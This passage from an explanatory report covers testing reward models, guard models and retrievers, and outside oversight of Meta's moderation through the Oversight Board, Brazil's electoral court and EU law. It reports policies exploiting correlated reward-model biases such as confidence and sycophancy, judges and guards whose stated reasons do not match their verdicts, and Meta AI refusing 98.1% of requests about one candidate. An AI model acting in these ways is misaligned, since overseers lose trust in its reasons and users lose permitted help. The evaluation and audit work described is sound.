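To look for a cause, Lai and colleagues checked the judges' reasons. In one of their examples, a user describes freezing during a presentation. A judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply to the clinical one, but its stated reason is that the sympathetic reply has bullet points. A policy trained by such a judge could learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy. The table gives each judge's accuracy and the share of its correct verdicts that had unsound reasons, both in percent.

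| Benchmark | Accuracy, Qwen3-14B | Accuracy, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 40.0 | 59.0 |
| RewardBench 2 (pairs) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 20.1 | 36.7 |
| PPE-Preference | 65.2 | 65.1 | 36.9 | 62.4 |

Training a judge on correct verdicts alone can make its reasons less sound. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B that way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose to 75.5%, but so did its rate of unsound reasons, to 46.9%. When they rewarded it only for a correct verdict with sound reasons, accuracy reached 76.3% and the rate of unsound reasons fell to 29.2%. Judges trained this way also produced better policies.

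Two judges are too few to establish that unsound reasons caused the collapse, since the judges also differ in size and training. The measure is also partly circular, because Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote most of the model reasons and then assessed whether each judge's reasons matched them, and it had the lowest rate of unsound reasons of any model tested. The researchers did check its assessments against those of human annotators. The method can't be used on a reward model that outputs only a number.

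### A length penalty with side effects

Developers often test a reward model, find a bias and correct it. Many reward models favour long answers, so developers commonly correct for length. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model being trained can no longer raise its score by writing longer answers, it may instead exploit another bias that is correlated with length.

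They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on a public set of prompts. The reward model was the same Llama-based Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. They subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ · (number of tokens / 100)

They trained with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an answer cut from 204 tokens to 170 loses 2.7 fewer points.

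| Measure | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the policy stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| ROC-AUC of stated confidence (correct against wrong answers) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 41% |

TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the policy has to answer in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change, so a developer who checked only MMLU and length would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage.

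Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" because they take up tokens, and that reward models already prefer confident answers, as Fein and colleagues had found. But stated confidence rose by only 4 points, while accuracy fell by 15. Short answers also leave less room to work out a fact, which could lower accuracy without changing confidence. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

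A length penalty also does not affect every bias linked to length. The researchers examined 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. The penalty did not significantly affect how often the policy sycophantically changed its answers, although this difference in length suggested that it might increase flattery.

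### Why a fixed test set can't settle it

Fixing a reward model may raise or lower the true reward, and it may also shift some other bias. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers (the audit distribution) can always distinguish these outcomes, even if the tester knows the true reward of every answer.

The proof is an example in which an answer has three features, which can be thought of as length, confidence and quality. Each is measured in standard deviations from its average.

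true reward = quality

reward model = length + confidence + quality

reward model after the fix = confidence + quality

The three features are independent in the audit distribution. The fix looks perfect there because length no longer affects the score and the other two features count exactly as before.

The policy's own answers may be different. Suppose that before training, length has a correlation of a with confidence and q with quality, while confidence and quality are uncorrelated. If the features follow bell curves, training to the KL-regularised optimum raises the average of each feature by the sum of its correlations with the rewarded features, divided by β (a rewarded feature's correlation with itself is 1).

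| | Rise in confidence | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original reward model | (1 + a) / β | (1 + q) / β |
| Trained on the fixed one | 1 / β | 1 / β |
| Effect of the fix | −a / β | −q / β |

The effect of the fix depends entirely on a and q, which describe the policy and appear nowhere in the audit. With β = 1, four policies give four different outcomes:

| a | q | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
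|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful fix |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, but another bias has shifted |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

When q is negative, this policy's longer answers tend to be worse, so rewarding length was lowering quality. When q is positive, the reward for length happened to be improving quality, so removing it lowers quality. Each audit score is the same in all four rows.

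The row marked as substitution qualifies even though confidence goes down, because the definition counts a shift in either direction. If a were −0.5, meaning that the policy's longer answers hedge more, confidence would rise by 0.5 and quality would still fall by 0.25. This pattern occurred in the length experiment.

The choice of audit answers can also matter. In a second example, the reward model's score also depends on the square of length. When the audit answers had the same average length as the policy's, the fix lowered the true reward by 0.10. When they were 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the fix estimated the direction of the bias incorrectly, so it rewarded length and raised the true reward by 0.14.

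The theorem shows that an audit containing no information about the policy can't certify a fix for every policy. Audit scores can still reveal problems, as they did with the spoiled reward models in Malik and colleagues' experiment. If the test answers come from the policy itself and β is known, a developer can partly get around the theorem by reweighting the answers by exp(reward/β) to estimate what training would do. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the original policy rarely produced.

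### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. For five, the true reward fell in at least one setting. For another twelve, the papers measured an improvement in the policy's answers but didn't report enough about other biases to rule out a shift in them. For the remaining thirteen, the papers didn't measure the effect on the policy's quality. No paper had the evidence needed to certify that its fix worked, and none measured the trained policy's confidence.

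The twelve fixes with better policies may well have worked as intended, since missing evidence doesn't mean that a fix failed. The review also holds older papers to a standard that its authors had only just proposed, though they apply it to their own work too. One of the five is Fein and Lamparth's earlier method for removing a bias from the hidden state. When they retested it with best-of-n sampling, it still improved the answers for four of five reward models.

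Another of the five, *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025), fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it. On one set of prompts, this cut the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But that figure pools answers to different questions, while a policy can raise its reward only by choosing among answers to the same question. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now scored shorter ones higher, and three of the four had a stronger length bias than before. On a set of maths problems, the same four ended up with a stronger bias toward long answers than before. Best-of-n sampling with the corrected models gave mixed results, and with one of them accuracy on the maths problems fell by 3.6 points.

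### Testing on the policy's own answers

Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward model by applying both it and the uncorrected version to the same fixed policy, either through best-of-n sampling or in a short run of reinforcement learning. They recommend comparing the quality of the answers and, at a minimum, their length, confidence and sycophancy. The developer should repeat the test with at least one more policy from a different line of models, and report how far the correction changed the overall scale of the scores. Scale matters because doubling every score leaves ranking accuracy unchanged but has the same effect on training as halving β.

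A second theorem is that this evidence is enough to distinguish the outcomes. The proof is short because the test measures the quantities that define the outcomes.

The best-of-n version needs a modest amount of computing. An 8-billion-parameter reward model takes about eight minutes to score the roughly 7,500 answers in RewardBench 2. Best-of-16 sampling on 1,000 prompts with two policies produces 32,000 answers. Scoring them before and after the correction would take a little over an hour at that rate, plus the time to generate them. Judging the results would take longer, because the test selects 4,000 answers and people would need about 130 hours to assess them at two minutes each. The reinforcement learning version would need even more resources, since two policies, two versions of the reward model and four seeds make 16 training runs.

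The test also assumes that someone can measure true quality. That is easy for trivia and maths, but developers mostly need reward models for tasks whose answers no one can simply check. A language model can replace human judges, but it may share the reward model's biases.

The list of biases also has to be right. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o, for example, left out sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their test can rule out substitution only among the biases on the list. Searches over single tokens and experiments that add or remove one feature at a time could suggest biases to add, but a longer list produces more false alarms. With three unrelated biases and a 5% chance of a false alarm for each, the chance of at least one is 14%. The test also compares averages, so it would miss a policy that became overconfident about medicine and equally underconfident about history.

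Best-of-n sampling takes less compute than reinforcement learning, but it may not change a policy enough to reveal a fault in the reward model. Picking the best of 16 answers produces a KL divergence of only 1.8 from the original policy, and reinforcement learning can produce a much larger one. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, the three Llama-based reward models did best of all 17 in best-of-16 sampling but barely improved the same chatbot in reinforcement learning. A developer who plans to use a reward model for reinforcement learning should therefore include at least one short training run in the test.

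## How can gatekeepers be tested and overseen once they are in use?

A reward model is no longer needed once training ends, but a guard model, moderation model or retriever makes new decisions every day, often about inputs its developers did not anticipate. Its operator can find some faults before deployment by testing it on labelled examples. Others appear only in live traffic, and some come to light only when a court or an independent group demands the evidence.

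### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

An operator choosing a guard usually sees one F1 score per model, often from test sets where about half the examples are harmful. Testers can make a more useful comparison by setting each guard's threshold to produce the false positive rate the operator can tolerate, then comparing how many harmful messages each one catches.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared two guards this way. LeanGuard is a classifier with 395 million parameters. GuardReasoner-1B is about three times as large and writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Both were trained on the same 127,465 examples, and their average F1 scores were almost equal, at 82.9 and 82.1. But at a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful cases and GuardReasoner only 10.1%. On the 10 million messages of the base-rate example, both would wrongly flag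 99,900 harmless messages. LeanGuard would catch 4,480 of the 10,000 harmful ones, and GuardReasoner 1,010.

Na's explanation is that GuardReasoner's scores cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose a guard scores 90% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones at 0.99. No threshold can separate the two groups, so an operator who can't accept a 5% false positive rate has to give up nearly all the recall. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, because equal scores would stay equal.

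Na took GuardReasoner's score from the probability it assigned to its verdict word. Averaging the verdicts of several runs might spread the scores out more. Na also built LeanGuard, so another team should repeat the comparison. Even LeanGuard missed more than half of the harmful cases at this threshold, which its F1 of 82.9 does not show.

Confirming a low false positive rate takes a large test. A guard that flags none of 3,000 harmless messages probably has a rate below 0.1%, and showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 messages. Ordinary traffic can supply these with little human effort, because people need to check only the ones the guard flags.

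The test set should also resemble the inputs the guard will screen. LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner's F1 while reading at most 512 tokens of each input. Na suggests that this was enough because most public benchmarks use short texts or put the decisive content early. An operator who screens long conversations should test the guard on some that turn harmful near the end.

To test a retriever, the operator fixes the number of documents the chatbot will receive, say ten, and measures recall within that number. Testers also have to look for relevant documents by other means, such as keyword search or reading a small collection in full, because labeling only what the retriever returned would leave out the documents it missed. The test set should include long documents with the answer buried in them and documents that repeat the name in the question without answering it, since both kinds have misled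 dense retrievers.

### Languages, groups and probabilities

Splitting the results by language, dialect and topic can reveal errors that don't show up in the average, but it requires a larger sample. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages in one dialect and 1% in another. Testers need about 2,300 harmless messages from each dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A benchmark with 100 Tamil examples is too small to detect a difference of that size.

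Testers can also change one word and check whether the guard's decision changes. If a guard passes a woman's photo captioned "my husband and I at the beach" but flags the same photo captioned "my wife and I at the beach", the photo can't be the reason. Meta would have reason to run this test, since the Oversight Board, which reviews its moderation decisions, overturned Instagram's removal of a Brazilian Portuguese post celebrating relationships among women. According to The Advocate's *Meta mishandled lesbian content on Instagram*, the Board warned of Meta's "repeated errors" with such posts.

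Testers need a sample of real traffic to check a guard's calibration, because a probability that was accurate in training can be badly wrong in use. Suppose a guard learned from data in which half the messages were harmful, and it gives a new message a 0.9 probability of harm. In the training data, harmful messages got that score nine times as often as harmless ones. If only one message in 1,000 is harmful in real traffic, a message with that score has a 0.9% chance of being harmful. The error does little damage if the operator uses the score only to rank messages, but it matters a great deal if the operator deletes everything above 0.9 and sends everything between 0.5 and 0.9 to a person. To correct it, testers group real messages by score, count how many in each group are harmful, and adjust the probabilities to match.

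### New backbones and silent trials

All these results may no longer hold when the backbone changes, because a new version may embed the same text differently. The operator should then compare the old and new versions' decisions message by message on the same labelled set. Suppose both versions classify 95% of 10,000 messages correctly. The new one may still have corrected 300 old errors and made 300 new ones. If most of the new errors are in one language, its speakers will notice them before an operator who checks only overall accuracy.

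With a retriever, the operator also has to embed the whole library again, since vectors from two models aren't comparable. An outside company that supplies the backbone may update it without telling customers. An easy way to detect this is to embed the same few sentences every day and check that the vectors stay the same. In its 2025 principles for evaluating safeguards against misuse, the UK AI Security Institute asks developers to collect evidence that a safeguard works before release and to plan how they will reassess it afterward.

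The next step is a silent trial, in which the new gatekeeper scores live traffic but the old one still makes the decisions. People then label a sample of the cases on which the two disagree. This is efficient because the cases on which they agree don't help to show which is better. The trial also tests the new gatekeeper on slang, formats and subjects that no benchmark contains.

The trial should last long enough to include unusual days. Meta's systems suspended the No Kings account on a day of nationwide protests, and a trial in a quiet week would probably have missed such a fault. A silent trial also can't show how people will react to the new model. Spammers have no reason to change their wording until it starts blocking them, so recall may fall in the weeks after launch.

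### Looking for what got through

People can complain when a platform removes their posts, so the operator hears about many wrongful removals. Harmful posts that the gatekeeper allows are harder to count. The only unbiased way to estimate their number is to have people review a random sample of everything it allowed.

If 1 in 2,000 passed items is a miss, a sample of 20,000 will contain ten misses on average, but there is only a 54% chance that it will contain at least ten. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need to check about 31,400 items, which would take 262 hours at 30 seconds each. Finding exactly ten misses in 20,000 items would still give only a rough estimate, since the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 4,200 to 1 in 1,100.

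The reviewers' own mistakes are a bigger problem than the hours reviewing takes. If they wrongly call one harmless item in 1,000 harmful, a sample of 20,000 will produce about 20 false misses on top of the ten real ones, and the estimated rate will be three times too high. A second person should check every suspected miss. The reviewers also shouldn't know what the gatekeeper decided, because people tend to agree with a machine's decision. Mixing passed and blocked items in one queue hides that decision and lets reviewers measure both types of error.

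Reviewers can find misses faster by checking more of the items that scored just below the threshold. Suppose that 5% of passed items lie in that range and contain 60% of the misses. One in 167 items in the range is then a miss, so about 1,670 reviews should find ten. But reviewers must still check some items with low scores, because someone who has learned how to get past the gatekeeper will produce messages that it scores as perfectly safe.

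Outsiders can't draw a random sample of what a platform let through, but they can submit test cases. Before Brazil's election of October 2026, researchers sent Facebook 15 advertisements in Portuguese containing election disinformation. Amnesty International's *Brazil* (2026) reports that Meta's review missed more than half of them. Amnesty made sure that none went live. The test shows that a small group without access to Meta's systems could find serious failures. It doesn't show how much disinformation gets through in practice, because Amnesty chose which advertisements to test. The miss rate is also very uncertain with only 15 advertisements. Eight misses, for example, would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from 27% to 79%.

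### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

Meta set up the Oversight Board to review its decisions on individual posts. In June 2026 the Board published *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, its first decision about a permanent account ban. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board agreed that Meta was right to disable the account.

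The Board mainly criticised Meta's process. Meta hadn't promptly reviewed either threat, and it acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. The Board also thought Meta had treated the account holder poorly, because quicker action on his earlier violations would have given him more chances to change his behaviour. When an Instagram account breaks content rules, Meta restricts its live broadcasting. The next step is to disable the account permanently, because Meta doesn't use temporary suspensions for these violations. Meta set the threshold for a 30-day restriction at five strikes on one web page and ten on another.

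More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation material they had never posted, or had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls many of the comments anecdotal, and they can't show how often this happens, because people who lose an account unfairly are more likely to write in than people who lose one fairly.

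Under the principles in the decision, all social media companies should publish clear rules and penalties, and tell users which rule they broke and how to appeal. They should also disclose any government request and explain what part automation played in the review and the penalty. McConnell, a member of the Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that users should learn "whether and how AI was used".

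The Board objects to handling appeals by sending a case through the same automated process again and expecting a different answer. Na's experiment supports this objection. When Na had a reasoning guard redo its written reasoning several times and took the majority verdict, the verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. Repeating the process can correct a chance error but not a consistent one. The Board wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing, which at least adds new information, and wants companies to prioritise human review in difficult cases. It also asks them to publish the number of disabled accounts by rule, region and language.

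Meta itself had referred the case to the Oversight Board. Its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, which predates the decision, lists the review among developments that would help Meta increase transparency. Because the case was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations for Meta to accept or refuse. McConnell credits Meta with launching an AI support assistant earlier in the year that helps users see why Meta removed their content and how to appeal. The Board still cannot hear appeals from people who have lost their accounts.

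### Orders from Brazil's electoral court

Courts can force a company to respond. On 23 September 2026, Meta briefly stopped President Lula's campaign page from running political advertisements. *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions* (Martins, 2026) reports that Meta said some of the page's activities broke its rules but didn't name the activities or the rules. Meta lifted the restriction after the campaign appealed.

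The campaign took a wider complaint to Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on 10 October, saying that Meta was favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Five days later, according to Wallace, a judge ordered Meta to treat the candidates equally or be fined 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. The full court unanimously upheld the order the next day (Richter, 2026, *TSE decide manter ordem para Meta garantir isonomia a candidatos*).

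The court's summary, *Representação nº 0602746-69.2026.6.00.0000* (TSE, 2026), lists 17 orders that applied until the end of the runoff. Meta had to stop reducing the reach of political posts about either candidate, except where the law allowed it. It also had to reverse its mistaken restrictions on the Lula campaign's advertising account, have people review automatic restrictions on the campaigns' accounts, and apply the same standard to both candidates in its chatbot, Meta AI.

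On 20 October, five days before the vote, Meta said it had complied. People would now review any automatic restriction on a presidential campaign's advertising account within two hours, according to WGAU's *Meta tells Brazil's electoral court it treats Lula and Flávio Bolsonaro equally* (2026). Meta again denied any bias.

The court later found that Meta had carried out some orders fully, some late and others, including the human review, only in part. Meta's report on suspended advertisements was incomplete for about a fifth of the records. Meta's own data showed that, before the company made corrections, Meta AI had refused 24.7% of requests about one candidate and 98.1% of requests about the other.

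A gap that large needs an explanation, but it doesn't prove bias by itself, because users may have asked different questions about the two men. Meta could have settled the matter before the campaign began by asking the chatbot identical questions with only the name changed.

On 10 November the court fined Meta 7.5 million reais, charging 500,000 a day for three days and a million a day for six. Richter (2026), in *TSE multa Meta em R$ 7,5 milhões por descumprir decisão nas eleições*, reports that the vote was unanimous. The fine was for late and incomplete compliance and for opaque answers, some in a foreign language or with only aggregate data. The court did not find that Meta had meant to favour anyone. Proving that would take strong evidence of intent, and the fast procedure for election complaints does not allow technical investigation. Meta's lawyers called the accusations false, and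 Richter reports that the court will continue to investigate.

The fine is about $1.5 million, less than four minutes of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. The orders probably had more effect than the fine, because they got the campaign's advertising restored and forced Meta to produce refusal figures that nobody outside the company could have calculated. But the court had to judge compliance from documents, most of which only Meta could supply, and in its judgment it called for effective auditing of such systems.

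The promise of a two-hour review also has limits. It covered only the advertising accounts of two campaigns, so it would have taken Meta little effort. The No Kings account was offline for roughly 90 minutes, so a reviewer could have met the two-hour deadline and still restored it after the damage was done. Accounts like that need a review before they are suspended, which Meta's cross-check programme can require. In a statement on both cases, the Oversight Board (2026) said it was unclear why No Kings wasn't in the programme. It added that Meta's mistakes with Lula's advertising accounts should have gone to expert reviewers, and that Meta still had no public measures of how well its enforcement works during elections.

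### What European law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some of these protections. Article 17, which the digital rights group SMEX cites in its response to the Board's decision, requires a platform to give reasons when it removes a post, reduces its visibility or suspends an account. The platform must name the rule and the facts it relied on, and say whether it used automation. Under Article 20, users of all but the smallest platforms have at least six months to complain for free, and the platform can't decide the complaint by automation alone. Article 21 lets these users take the dispute to an independent body, whose decisions aren't binding.

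In the EU, platforms that moderate with automated tools must publish indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must also break these indicators down by official EU language and pay for an independent audit every year.

But "error rate" can mean several things. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts, 10,000 of them wrongly. Of the people whose posts were wrongly removed, 20% appeal, compared with 2% of those whose posts were rightly removed, and the reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

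| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removals that were wrong | 10,000 of 100,000 | 10% |
| Share of removals reversed on appeal | 2,000 of 100,000 | 2% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 2,000 of 3,800 | 53% |

A platform that reported only reversals would put its error rate at 2%, when the true rate is 10%. The reversal rate would also fall if the platform made appeals harder to find. Only a random sample of removals gives the true rate, and none of the three measures counts harmful posts that stayed up.

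The EU's AI Act regulates systems by their use. Its high-risk category includes systems that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or decide who gets public benefits, as well as many medical devices. A classifier that reads tissue slides for diagnosis would usually count as high-risk. The category doesn't include ordinary content moderation, or guard models as such.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, check their training data for bias, keep logs, and design the systems so a person can understand and override them. Providers must also declare the systems' accuracy and monitor them after sale. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, so the date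 that applies depends on that amendment.

### Explanation, appeal and audit

A language model can easily write a fluent reason for every removal, but it is hard to make these explanations accurate, and the stated reason may have nothing to do with the decision. Na examined a reasoning guard's internal state as it wrote and found that its confidence in the verdict was about 0.67 both near the start of the reasoning and at the end, so the verdict seems to have been settled before the reasons appeared. This was a small model, and larger ones may use their reasoning more. An operator can check an explanation by deleting the passage it cites and running the model again. If the verdict stays the same, the explanation probably left something out.

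Detailed explanations can also help people evade the rules. Telling a user which post broke which rule reveals little, since a spammer can learn as much by posting variations and seeing which ones stay up. Showing the exact score would be much riskier, because the spammer could make small changes and keep each one that lowered it. A platform can tell users which rule they broke and which passage broke it, and show auditors the scores and thresholds in confidence. The Brazilian court similarly relied partly on sealed documents.

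Having people decide appeals is expensive, but a rough calculation suggests that a company of Meta's size could afford it as long as most appeals came from real people. According to McConnell, Meta disables billions of accounts a year. If these led to 10 million appeals and each took ten minutes, the reviews would take about 1.7 million hours, or more than 900 people working for a year. At $20 an hour, that would cost $33 million, less than 0.02% of Meta's revenue. The figures for appeals, time and pay are invented.

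That condition is the main difficulty. Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second. That person could presumably file appeals as quickly. The paper proposes mandatory human review before a permanent ban, but only for established accounts that a person runs. Similarly, the Digital Services Act doesn't require platforms to give reasons for removing deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. The paper's proposal wouldn't guarantee human review for new users with a genuine complaint, but they usually have less to lose than a business with years of customers.

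Human review before a ban also causes delay, and in the journalist's case the delay left threats against her online. Skeadas and colleagues suggest considering a temporary restriction during the review. That would suit a threat of violence, because wrongly silencing someone for a few hours does much less harm than a shooting. It would be less suitable for a campaign account on the eve of an election, unless the platform restricted only the post in question.

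Appeals also miss errors that the affected people don't know about. A user can't contest a document that a retriever never returned, and the target of a threat may not know that a classifier passed it. Of these remedies, only audits can find such errors, and only if the auditor chooses the sample. Skeadas and colleagues want platforms to publish AI errors and reversal rates, but an outsider can't verify a published rate without seeing the cases behind it. An auditor could check the rate by drawing 20,000 passed items at random and having people label them without knowing the platform's decisions. This would cost about as much as a month's work by one reviewer.
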